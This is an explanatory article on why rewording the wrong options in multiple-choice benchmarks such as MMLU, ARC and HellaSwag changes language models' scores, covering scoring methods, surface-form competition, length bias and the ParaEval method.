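# Rewording the wrong options in multiple-choice tests of AI models: why scores change and what the change shows

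## How multiple-choice tests score a model, and what counts as rewording a wrong option

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, which lets it continue a passage or answer a question. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice because a computer can mark them easily. Their scores are less reliable than they look, because a model can lose many points when researchers change only the wrong options, sometimes even when the new wording means the same as the old. A distractor stress test reruns a benchmark with only the wrong options changed.

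A school science exam includes the question "Which property of air does a barometer measure?", with the options speed, pressure, humidity and temperature. The question is called the stem. "Pressure", which the examiners mark as correct, is the key, and the three wrong options are distractors. Together these make up one item.

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model picks the key. It is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the accuracy that blind guessing would reach on average (25% with four options). *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a common correction that subtracts the chance level from the accuracy, divides the result by the difference between a perfect score and chance, and counts anything below zero as zero. A model with 40% accuracy on a four-option test gets a corrected score of 0.2. On the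 same test, a ten-point drop in accuracy lowers the corrected score by two thirds if the model starts at 40%, but by less than a sixth if it starts at 90%.

### What MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag test

Work on distractors often uses three benchmarks. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of them, MMLU. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students gathered the questions by hand from practice exams and other free sources. Online workers with no special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, which is partly an educated guess because they lacked human scores for some of the exams.

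The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. By late 2024 OpenAI's o1 had reached 91.8%, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), and the test no longer separates the best models. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without MMLU scores, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Developers still use multiple-choice tests when money or time is short, especially during training, when they want a quick measure of an unfinished model. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) still call them the standard for evaluating models during training.

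The barometer question comes from ARC, a set of 7,787 science questions from exams for pupils of roughly 8 to 13. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) sorted the questions with two simple programs. One searched a large collection of web text for a sentence that matched the stem and an option. The other measured how often words from the stem and words from an option occur close together. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and the remaining 5,197 became the Easy Set. The barometer question is in the Easy Set, since many sentences on the web mention barometers and air pressure together. A Challenge question asks which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking. The key is "luster", but "mineral" occurs unusually often near the distractor "hardness". So the label "Challenge" depends partly on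 the wrong options. With different ones, the word-counting program might have picked the key, and the question would have gone into the Easy Set.

HellaSwag tests everyday common sense. Each item gives the start of a video caption or a how-to article and four possible endings, one of them real. In one item about driving, a wrong ending advises stopping at a red light for no more than two seconds. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (*HellaSwag*, 2019) built the test because the wrong endings in its predecessor, SWAG, contained clues that they were wrong. BERT, a Google model from 2018, scored 86.7% on SWAG and still scored 74.8% when it received only the endings.

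To fix this, the researchers had a language model write far more wrong endings than they needed. They trained a classifier to tell real endings from machine-written ones, then repeatedly replaced the fakes it spotted most easily until its accuracy stopped falling. Human workers removed fakes that seemed realistic. People scored 95.6% on the resulting test, and the best model of the time scored 47.3%.

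A high score on any of these tests can also come from contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists paraphrases, translations and write-ups of solutions among the sources of contamination, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. For example, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many duplicates with the same meaning as test items in the training data of the open model Olmo 3, despite its developers' strong efforts to filter duplicates out. In controlled experiments, training on such duplicates raised accuracy on one reasoning benchmark by up to 22 points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat.

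Wrong options can leak into a model's training data along with the right answers. Deng and colleagues hid a wrong option in multiple-choice items and found that some commercial models could guess the missing text. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites this result as a sign of exposure. That inference is reasonable, because nobody could work out from physics alone that an examiner once chose "humidity" as a wrong answer. Some wrong options, however, such as the next number in a series, can be guessed without any leak.

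### Three ways to read off a model's answer

A pupil ticks a box. With a language model, somebody has to decide what counts as ticking, and researchers use three main methods.

In option-text scoring, the prompt contains the stem and none of the options. A test program appends each option in turn and computes how probable the model finds that text as a continuation. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so for an option made of tokens t₁ to tₙ the score is a sum:

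log-likelihood = log P(t₁ | stem) + log P(t₂ | stem, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | stem, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The log-likelihood is normally negative, and a value closer to zero means the option is more probable. If a model gives "pressure" a probability of 0.30 after the barometer stem and "humidity" a probability of 0.05, the log-likelihoods are about −1.2 and −3.0, so "pressure" scores higher. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer, although the model processes each option separately. Since every extra token lowers the sum, many test programs divide it by the number of characters or tokens. Others subtract the log-likelihood that the option has without the question, to offset the advantage of phrases that are common in any context.

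A lettered prompt instead shows the stem and all the options, labelled A to D, and ends with "Answer:". To score MMLU this way, Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the four letters as the next token and took the most probable letter as its answer. Such prompts often include a few solved examples, and theirs had up to five. The model has the whole list in this format, but it must also match its choice to the right letter, which is hard for small models. Qian and colleagues also describe a hybrid, in which the prompt lists the options without letters and the program still scores their full text.

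In the remaining method, the model writes out its answer and may reason for several paragraphs first. A separate program then extracts the chosen option, either by searching for patterns such as "the correct answer is B" or by using a second language model trained for the job. *Global PIQA* (2025), a common-sense test in more than 100 languages, uses written answers for models tuned to follow instructions, which include nearly all commercial models. It uses option-text scoring for base models, which have only learned to predict text.

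### How far the methods disagree

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared letter probabilities with two ways of extracting choices from written answers: a set of 18 search patterns, and xFinder, a language model trained for the task. They ran eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a corrected version of MMLU and on two science tests, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA. The largest gap between methods under a single prompt was 10 points. It occurred on OpenBookQA, with no instruction about how to phrase the answer, where Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.0% by search pattern, 85.2% by xFinder and 87% by letter probability. When the prompt required a fixed answer format, all three scores were between 87.2% and 87.4%. Most of the 10-point gap therefore arose because the search patterns missed answers that the model had phrased in its own way.

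The three methods disagree on individual answers more than their average scores suggest. Across the eight models on the corrected MMLU, their averages stayed within about two points of each other, even without a fixed format. To check individual answers, Molfese and colleagues had four people read 1,000 responses and identify the intended choice. They then compared these readings with each method's results using Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and here runs up to 100. Under the free-form prompt, agreement with the human readers was 95.8 for xFinder's larger version and 90.7 for the search patterns. It was only 74.7 for letter probability, because the most probable letter is quite often not the answer the model writes down.

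When a second model is used to extract answers, it can answer the question itself and credit the tested model with knowledge that model never showed. xFinder, one such extractor, was given texts that listed every option and said only that one of them was correct. It should have reported no valid answer, but its larger version picked an option in 59% of the MMLU cases, and usually the right one.

That comparison did not include option-text scoring, although Janeiro and colleagues cite it as if it did, and as if the gap exceeded ten points. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) is the better source for the contrast between option text and letters. It tested 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with no solved examples in the prompt and with option-text scores divided by the number of tokens. The gaps are several times larger.

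| Benchmark | Letter probability, average accuracy | Option-text scoring, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |

Which format gives the higher score depends on the benchmark. Lee and colleagues explain this by the kind of task. A stem like "Which of the following…" makes little sense unless the options are in view, whereas HellaSwag asks for a continuation, which is what a language model learns to produce. This explanation seems right for whole benchmarks but works poorly for single questions. When the researchers used hand-written rules based on it to choose a format for each question, all 22 models had lower accuracy on MMLU than when the better format was used throughout.

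Such choices can decide which model looks best. Qian and colleagues took six Norwegian models that differed only in their training text and scored them under two plausible set-ups. The second ranking was largely the reverse of the first. The set-ups differed in format, length correction, averaging and the measure of success, so the result doesn't show that format alone caused the reversal.

### Four changes to a wrong option

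Researchers use words like "paraphrase" and "perturbation" for quite different edits. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) paraphrases the stem and leaves the options unchanged. Janeiro and colleagues reworded the key and the distractors separately, and saw accuracy fall by 6 to 13 points when they reworded only the distractors. But they asked the paraphrasing model for short, medium and long versions of each option, so their edits changed length as well as wording.

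The barometer item makes it easier to keep the edits apart. Suppose the only thing that changes is the distractor "humidity".

| Kind of change | "Humidity" becomes | Who should still answer "pressure" |
|---|---|---|
| Same-meaning rewording | "dampness" | Anyone who chose it for a reason |
| Change of length or style | "the quantity of water vapour present in the air" | Anyone who chose it for a reason |
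| Replacement by another wrong claim | "colour" | Anyone who knows what a barometer measures |
| Replacement by a deliberately harder wrong claim | "density" | Anyone who knows it well enough to tell pressure from density |

Rewording a wrong option without changing its meaning leaves the item logically the same. The four options still make the same claims, so even a test-taker with patchy knowledge has no new reason to switch answers. This also holds for a longer or more formal version, as long as it adds no new claim. But such a version changes how the list looks. One long option among three single words stands out, and a test-taker who guesses by appearance may become more or less likely to choose it. If researchers change wording and length together, they cannot tell which of the two changed the score.

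Replacing a wrong option, unlike rewording it, changes what the test-taker has to rule out. A pupil asked what a barometer measures may never have heard of barometers but know that thermometers measure temperature, hygrometers humidity and anemometers wind speed. If those three quantities are the wrong options, she can pick "pressure" by elimination. If "density" replaces "humidity", elimination leaves her with two candidates. A wrong answer now would not make her inconsistent, because the old item never tested whether she knew what a barometer does, and the new one comes closer to doing so. Replacing "humidity" with "colour" would have made the question no harder for her. A replaced distractor can therefore raise or lower accuracy, and the size of the change depends as much on the new distractor as on the pupil.

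A model with full knowledge of the key will still choose it after any of the four changes, provided the new option really is wrong. The one exception is a stem that asks which option *best* describes something, because the key is then correct only in comparison with the other options. In one such ARC item, the key describes a mineral as "a natural substance that makes up rocks". That is the best of the four descriptions, but if a reworded option were more exact, an expert would be right to switch to it.

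HellaSwag is the best-known case of making wrong options deliberately harder. One older system scored 59% on SWAG, the earlier benchmark, and 33.3% on HellaSwag. But HellaSwag also added how-to articles and longer passages, so the harder wrong endings can't explain the whole drop.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark and 68% after the wrong options are reworded. The model may have relied on remembered items or elimination, without the knowledge the first score suggested. The scoring method may be sensitive to wording that wouldn't affect a reader who understood it. Or the new items may be harder, or contain errors. The 12-point drop may combine these causes, and the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

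## Why new wording changes the score when each option's text is scored separately

In option-text scoring, the option with the highest log P(option | stem) counts as the model's answer. This value depends on the option's exact text, so rewording an option can change which one ranks highest.

The method requires access to a model's probabilities, which the makers of closed models mostly withhold. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, therefore uses option-text scoring for models with public weights and written answers for the rest. The method also suits small models. Qian and colleagues checked how reliably different set-ups track the training of 26 models with 2 billion parameters, and option-text scoring was more reliable in 76% of its comparisons with other formats.

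### One claim, many wordings

People can express the same claim in many ways, and a language model spreads its probability over all of them. If each wording expresses only one claim, an option's probability is a product:

P(option | stem) = P(claim | stem) × P(wording | claim, stem)

A knowledge test is meant to measure the first factor, the probability the model gives to the claim. Rewording an option without changing its meaning changes only the second factor, the share of that probability that goes to the particular wording. A common phrase gets a larger share than a rare one.

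Suppose that after the barometer stem, a model gives a total probability of 0.6 to all the ways of saying "pressure" and 0.3 to all the ways of saying "humidity". The test uses an odd wording for the key, which gets only a fifth of the 0.6, so the key scores 0.12. It uses the usual name for the distractor, which gets three fifths of the 0.3, so the distractor scores 0.18. The program marks the model wrong, even though the model gives the right claim twice the probability of the wrong one.

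In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem that different wordings of a correct answer compete for the same probability. They asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. "USA" scored higher than "Canada", but when they reworded the correct answer as "U.S. of A.", "Canada" scored higher.

They also found a way to remove the competition between wordings. One of their test items is about why a bar closed. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-likelihood of about −16 and the equally good "it was 3:30 AM" about −20. The researchers then put the reason first and scored the same text, "the bar closed", each time. It scored about −12 after either reason. The benefit was much less clear on the full set of such items. Across eight models, the change in raw accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.6 points, for the largest model, to a gain of 4. Competition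 between wordings explains single items well, but this experiment doesn't show that it lowers large models' overall scores by many points.

Linguists who use probabilities to study grammar have a related problem. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats a sentence's probability as depending on both how likely its message is and whether it is grammatical. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about several moons. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing sentences that carry nearly the same message. The options of a multiple-choice item can't meet that condition because they have to make different claims.

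### A genetics question with new wording

Janeiro and colleagues at Meta, who did the most detailed study of this subject, report a 1-billion-parameter model's scores for an ARC-Easy item about genetics. The right-hand columns show the best-scoring wording they found for each option.

| Option | Score | Best wording found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes control inherited traits in organisms (key) | −20.1 | Genes govern heritable traits | −17.4 |
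| Genes are able to disappear and reappear in later generations | −30.3 | Genes can skip generations | −12.7 |
| Chromosomes can move around in the nucleus of a cell | −20.5 | Chromosomes move within the cell nucleus | −14.9 |

A fourth option, about corn plants, scores far below the others in any wording. With the original texts, the key has the highest score by a small margin. "Genes can skip generations" scores 17.6 higher than the sentence it replaces, which makes it about 44 million times as probable. If only the distractors are reworded, two of them score higher than the key's −20.1. The key still doesn't have the highest score when it is also given its best wording.

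Much of that jump comes from length. The new distractor has 26 characters and the old one has 61, but their scores per character are almost the same, at about −0.49 and −0.50. The meaning also changed slightly: people do say that a trait skips a generation, so the short version is harder to reject than a statement that genes disappear. The item shows how far a score can move, but it is a poor example of rewording that keeps the meaning the same.

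A question about speed gives a clearer example. The key, "They slow down", scores −9.9 and one distractor, "They speed up", scores −12.5, so the model seems able to answer the question. Their best rewordings are "Their speed decreases" (−8.2) and "Their speed increases" (−8.1). These match in form and length and score almost the same, so the model's first answer probably depended partly on the wording.

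*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows when other wordings cannot change the result. If the top option has a probability of 0.55 and the runner-up 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other text. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, the runner-up would reach only 0.45. This guarantee doesn't apply to the genetics item, where the key's probability is about two in a billion and nearly all the probability lies outside the listed options.

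### Models trained on the same content in different words

A single item can't show how much wording matters across a benchmark. Comparing ordinary models can't show it either, because they differ in what they have learned as well as in the phrases they were trained on. Janeiro and colleagues therefore trained their own models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on a collection of educational web text. At each size, they trained one model on the English original and another on a Spanish machine translation. They used a separate tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, for each language, and the two produced tokens of nearly equal average length. Without this step, the Spanish options would have had more tokens and lower sums.

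They also trained another English model with 1 billion parameters on text that a machine had translated into Spanish and back, so it learned from roughly the same content as the first English model but in different wording. Three language models graded 500 of the Spanish translations and gave average marks of 4.5 out of 5 for meaning and 4.4 for completeness, so some content was probably lost.

On the original English ARC-Easy, the model trained on ordinary English scored 72.3% and the one trained on back-translated English 70.0%. On HellaSwag they scored 44.5% and 40.1%. Facts garbled by the double translation could explain part of each gap.

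The researchers then changed the options. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote five other wordings for each, and the test program kept whichever wording scored highest, with the original among the candidates. They call this method ParaEval when it covers every option. They also reworded the key and the distractors separately. For the models trained on ordinary English, the results on ARC were:

| Model and test | Original | Only distractors reworded | Only key reworded | All options reworded |
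|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, ARC-Easy | 72.3% | about 60% | 79.9% | 70.4% |
| 3 billion, ARC-Challenge | 46.9% | about 34% | 61.3% | 48.3% |
| 8 billion, ARC-Challenge | 54.4% | about 41% | 68.2% | 56.7% |

Rewording the distractors lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points, and rewording the correct answer raised it by 8 to 14. When every option was reworded, accuracy rose for the two larger models and changed by about two points at most for any model, though many individual answers changed. On HellaSwag, rewording the distractors lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points, and rewording every option lowered it by about three. Janeiro and colleagues suggest that some original distractors were easy to dismiss because they were badly phrased. That fits HellaSwag well, since a language model wrote its wrong endings and Claude may have smoothed out their oddities.

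Rewording also changes the scores of much larger models. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Nemotron-3-120B and GPT-OSS-120B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters. Rewording only the key raised their English scores by 3 to 6 points on ARC-Easy, 6 to 9 on ARC-Challenge and 8 to 13 on MMLU. Rewording all the options changed ARC scores by less than one point, raised MMLU by about one and lowered HellaSwag by about three. The researchers report no results for these four models with only the distractors reworded, so the 12-point drop can't be taken as a finding about large models.

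### Why picking the best wording lowers the score by itself

If each wrong option gets the highest-scoring of several wordings while the correct answer has only one, accuracy cannot rise, whatever the model knows. The drop of 12 to 13 points is therefore weaker evidence that the models' knowledge is shallow than it seems.

The model gets an item right when the key scores higher than all three distractors. When each distractor is given its highest-scoring wording from a set that includes the original, its score either rises or stays the same. A key that beats these wordings must also beat the originals, so the model already got right every item it gets right after the change. Accuracy can therefore fall but cannot rise. By the same reasoning, accuracy cannot fall if only the key is given its highest-scoring wording.

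This argument assumes that the researchers chose distractor wordings by score. They state that rule explicitly only for the key. They very likely applied it to the distractors too, since ParaEval chooses the wording of every option that way and the comparison was meant to examine ParaEval's parts separately.

Random noise can produce a large effect under this rule. If a model has no knowledge and each wording's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the key's expected score is 0 and the expected highest score among three distractors is 0.85. With six wordings for each distractor, there are 18 draws, and the expected highest score rises to 1.82. The expected gap between the key and the highest-scoring distractor more than doubles, although the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

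The table shows the resulting accuracy, first for the pure guesser and then for a model with some knowledge, where every wording of the key has an average score 1.5 standard deviations above the distractors' average. The last column repeats the measured results for the small English model on ARC-Easy.

| Options with six wordings | Pure guesser | Model with some knowledge | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
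| None | 25% | 70% | 72.3% |
| Distractors only | 5% | 39% | about 60% |
| Key only | 67% | 97% | 79.9% |
| All | 25% | 87% | 70.4% |

The guesser's figures come from counting. The key is one of 19 equally good candidates when only the distractors are reworded, and the guesser has a six-in-nine chance of picking it when only the key is reworded.

With independent noise, the knowledgeable model's score would have dropped 31 points, far more than the 12 in the experiment. Real wordings of one option resemble each other, so six of them are equivalent to fewer than six independent draws. The calculation shows that selection could produce a drop of 12 points or more in a model that has the relevant knowledge, but not how much of the observed drop comes from selection.

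The study's results suggest that selection matters a lot. On ARC-Easy, the best wording raised the average distractor's score by 1.79, making the distractor about six times as probable, and raised the average key's score by 1.50. With the key's gain included, the loss shrank from about 12 points to about two.

On MMLU, the smallest model scored 33.3%, not far above chance, and rewording only the key raised its score to 62.5%. A pure guesser would reach 67% with the same rewording. So the higher score probably doesn't mean that the model knew nearly two thirds of MMLU and the original phrasing hid it.

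Janeiro and colleagues also translated whole benchmarks into Spanish and back, which gave each option one new wording that nobody had picked for its score. The English models lost between 0.4 and 1.3 points on ARC-Easy and between 1.5 and 3.7 on HellaSwag when each option's score was divided by its length. These losses are much smaller than those from reworded distractors, though the comparison is rough because the stems and keys changed too and some effects may have cancelled out.

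The size of the effect also depends on which model writes the new wordings. When only the key was reworded on HellaSwag, the smallest English model gained 5.7 points with Claude's versions, 14.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5's and 3.5 with Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro's. The gain therefore reflects both the tested model and the set of rewordings.

### Why corrections for length and common phrases don't solve it

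As formulas, the usual corrections for short and common text are:

- score per character or token = log P(option | stem) ÷ length of the option
- PMI score = log P(option | stem) − log P(option)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the stem raises the probability of the option's text. If "U.S. of A." is rare everywhere, its probability is low both with and without the stem, so the rarity largely cancels out. Holtzman and colleagues estimated the probability without the stem by placing the option after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:", because models give unreliable probabilities for text without any context.

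Their results for the largest GPT-3 show that no correction is best everywhere:

| Benchmark | Raw sum | Divided by tokens | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

Holtzman and colleagues found that PMI gave the best result, or tied for it, on most of their benchmarks at every model size. On ARC-Easy, however, it lowered the largest model's score by ten points. They found many stock phrases among the correct answers there, such as the textbook line about ocean water that evaporates and condenses. Raw scoring favours familiar phrases, so it does well when the familiar phrase is usually the right answer. Part of a raw score on ARC-Easy may therefore come from wording, and that advantage disappears once a distractor gets an equally familiar phrase.

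*Under the Influence* (2026) explains that dividing an option's score by its length replaces the preference for short text with a bias that depends on how the tokenizer splits words. In that study's tokenizer, "himself" is two tokens and the other reflexive pronouns are one, so a per-token average treats the words differently for reasons unrelated to meaning.

Dividing by the number of characters causes the same problem in the genetics item. It removes nearly all the advantage of "Genes can skip generations", but in the original wording it gives the highest score to "Chromosomes can move around in the nucleus of a cell", at about −0.39 per character against −0.47 for the key. The model would therefore have been wrong even before the rewording.

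PMI corrects for a phrase's general popularity but not for any advantage it has after this particular kind of question, as a textbook expression may. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that PMI also marks down an option that would answer many different questions, even where it is correct, because such an option has a high probability without the stem. They also found that PMI generally lowered accuracy for models that benefit from having the options in the prompt.

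Janeiro and colleagues tested the corrections on the gap between their smallest English and Spanish models on ARC-Easy. The gap was 5.3 points with raw sums, 5.9 per character, 8.0 per token and 4.4 with PMI. When the models wrote out their answers instead, both scored about 33%. These results support the view that the corrections leave a wording problem in place, but the test is indirect. The Spanish model's prompts used the English words "Question" and "Answer", and changing those to Spanish cut the raw gap from 5.3 points to 4.0. A direct test would reword the distractors and compare the score drops under each correction, but the published drops are for raw sums.

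The corrections help little in tracking a model during training. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, dividing scores by character count beat the alternatives only 55% of the time. On whether scores rise steadily as training goes on, PMI won only 18% of its comparisons.

### Scoring each option by its best wording

If no formula can remove the effect of a single wording, a test can use several. ParaEval gives each option the score of its best version:

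option's score = the highest log P(wording | stem) among the original and its rewordings

The wrong options and the correct one are treated the same way, so random guessing still scores 25%. Janeiro and colleagues argue for using the maximum, reasoning that a model knows a fact if it gives a high probability to at least one reasonable way of stating it.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe a different ideal score, the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings of a claim. That sum is the first factor in the product above, P(claim | stem), so it comes closer to what a test should measure. Nobody can list every wording, but a program can add up the sampled ones. Janeiro and colleagues tried this with the small English model on ARC-Easy and got 71.2%, close to the 70.5% they got with the maximum, averaged over three training runs. When one wording is far more probable than the rest, it makes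 up most of the sum. Averaging the log-likelihoods works much worse, because a single clumsy paraphrase can greatly lower a good option's score. Averaging widened the gap between English and Spanish on ARC-Easy to 4.8 points.

With the maximum, that gap fell from 2.3 points to 0.3. On MMLU, the gap between the 3-billion-parameter models fell from 3.8 points to 0.5. On ARC-Easy, the gap between the two small English models fell from 2.3 points to 0.1. On HellaSwag, the model trained on back-translated text went from 4.4 points behind to 1.3 ahead. More wordings generally helped. With 13 versions per option, drawn from three paraphrasing models, the average gap on ARC-Easy was 0.5 points.

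ParaEval does not always close the gap. When scores were divided by the number of characters, it left a gap of 2.5 points on ARC-Easy. With Gemini's rewordings, it hardly changed the small gap on HellaSwag. Length may also matter more than the researchers suggest. In about three quarters of the English answers that went from right to wrong, the winning distractor was shorter than the key's best wording. The researchers note, however, that the shortest option wins about a third of the time both before and after rewording, and that always picking the shortest would score near chance.

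Before writing the paraphrases, Claude answered each question in its own words. Correct answers were added to the key's candidate wordings, but the distractors had no such extra source. An answer written for the question is likely to follow the stem naturally, so this probably also gave the key a small advantage whenever it was reworded, including in the full method. It cannot explain the drop from new distractors, because the key kept its original wording in that comparison.

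The method also depends on paraphrases that keep their meaning. The program removed duplicates and any wording that matched another option's, but neither step catches subtle changes in meaning. To look for those, members of the research team checked 20 paraphrases in each language, with two readers per language. All 20 Spanish paraphrases and 19 of the 20 English ones passed. The one that failed came from a question asking for two terms that describe weather. Claude had reworded the distractor "wind direction and amount of erosion" as a description of how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows, which no longer consists of two terms.

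One failure in a sample of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 25%. Even at 5%, an item with 15 new distractor wordings would have at least one faulty wording more than half the time, if faults occur independently. A program that keeps the best-scoring wording may also favour faulty ones, because the model is likely to assign a higher probability to a paraphrase that drifts towards the truth. The readers' time would be better spent checking the wordings the program keeps than checking a random sample.

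ParaEval needs no new training. Using six wordings per option roughly triples the amount of text. On eight Nvidia H100 processors, the average running time rose from 25 to 36 seconds for the smallest models and from 23 to 55 seconds for the largest of the three sizes. Writing the paraphrases takes extra work, but developers can reuse them for every model they test.

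## Why new wording changes the answer when the model reads all the options together

In a lettered prompt, a common phrase has no direct advantage over a rare one, because the program compares the probabilities of the letters, not of the options' texts. But the model processes the whole list before it answers, so changing one distractor can alter the probability of every letter. Distractors can affect the choice through their length, patterns in the set of options, elimination, and the model's memory of a list that appeared in its training data. Several of these factors can affect the same item, and few experiments isolate one of them.

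### Length and style as clues

Students who have to guess sometimes pick the longest option, because examiners often add words to make the correct option exactly right. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models also favor longer options. They used GPT-4o to write a longer version of every option without changing the question or hinting at the answer. Then they replaced one option in each item with its longer version and left the other three unchanged. In their example question about the capital of France, the wrong option "Berlin" becomes "Berlin, known for its vibrant culture and historical landmarks". The added words are true but irrelevant to the question.

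Their results on MMLU were:

| Model | Original | One distractor longer | Key longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.3% | 36.3% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.7% | 55.6% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.4% | 75.6% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5% | 53.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.8% | 70.6% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 83.3% | 89.7% |

A longer distractor lowered the smallest model's score from 60 to 36, turning at least 40% of its right answers into wrong ones. In a separate change to the same test, a longer correct option raised the score from 60 to 89, correcting at least 72% of the model's errors. The abstract of the published version, *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length*, describes the 36 as a drop from 89, which makes the loss sound like 53 points instead of 24.

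GPT-4o had the correct answer when it wrote the longer options, so its wording may have made the correct option easier to pick. The researchers checked 100 rewritten items and found one in which the question's meaning had changed. Even if the true rate were 5%, about the highest consistent with that sample, such items could not explain such large changes.

Length by itself doesn't explain them either. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write options of set lengths for Llama-3.1-8B. The score rose steadily as the key got longer, from 70.0% with keys of up to 10 words to 84.0% with keys of at least 20. As the distractor got longer, the score stayed between 60.7% and 64.5%, well above the 53.6% in the table, for which GPT-4o was given no length instruction. They don't explain this gap.

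The researchers also lengthened all three distractors. Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.8%, almost its original result, and Llama-3.1-70B rose from 78.8% to 82.4%. If the models simply preferred long options, this change should have lowered their scores at least as much as lengthening one distractor did. They may instead favour whichever option looks different from the rest, which would be the short correct answer when every distractor is long.

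*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) used models that process pictures as well as text, and added versions of the questions in which all four options are about the same length. In one test, the model gets a photograph of a bird and chooses among four descriptions that don't name the species.

| Model | All short | Short key, long distractors | All long | Long key, short distractors |
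|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 45.2% | 71.2% | 92.8% |
| o4-mini | 66.0% | 44.3% | 71.7% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 65.3% | 80.0% |

When the key was short, longer distractors lowered GPT-4o's score by 18 points and that of o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, by 22. Claude's score didn't drop on the bird test, but it fell 12 points on a similar test with dog breeds. The longer descriptions also contain more detail. This should make wrong ones easier to reject, because more features could conflict with the picture, although closely related birds share many features.

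Three long distractors clearly lowered scores here but barely did so in the MMLU test, possibly because the bird descriptions were lengthened with relevant details, while the MMLU options were lengthened with padding, such as a remark about Berlin's culture. The models also relied on length most when they had little other information. GPT-4o's loss shrank from 18 points to 6 when the descriptions named the species, and blurring the photographs strengthened the preference for long options.

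The researchers also computed which letter one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, would favour after each of its layers, the successive stages of its processing. On average across 200 bird items, the first layers showed no preference for a long distractor over the short key. A lasting preference appeared at layer 14, and the model had typically settled on its final answer by layer 24.

### Patterns in the set of options

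Test writers often create wrong options by changing part of the correct answer. Suppose the barometer question had the options "air pressure", "water pressure", "air temperature" and "wind speed". "Air pressure" shares a word with two of the others, so someone who saw only the list could guess that it was correct. Replacing "air temperature" with "how warm it is" would keep the option's meaning but remove part of this clue. Rewording an option can therefore change the answer of a model that uses such patterns, even when the meaning stays the same.

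Researchers look for these clues by removing the stem and asking the model to pick the correct option. The share of items it gets right is its option-only accuracy. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, measured it for 17 open models on six benchmarks. They left out chat models, which may refuse to answer without a question. Qwen2-72B scored 48.8% on MMLU without the questions, and the 17 models averaged 38.4% on ARC-Challenge. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag from the endings alone, compared with 89.2% on the full items. Either HellaSwag's filter for recognisable fake endings missed some clues, or the items were in the model's training data.

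Almost every model kept more than half of its ordinary MMLU score when the questions were removed. However, blind guessing scores 25%, so a model that gets 50% on the full test would keep half its score by guessing. The clues in the options also vary by subject. In algebra and logic, where the options are often numbers or combinations of true and false, all the models scored close to chance. This is easier to explain if the models need options that differ in ways that hint at the answer than if they had memorised whole lists of options in every subject.

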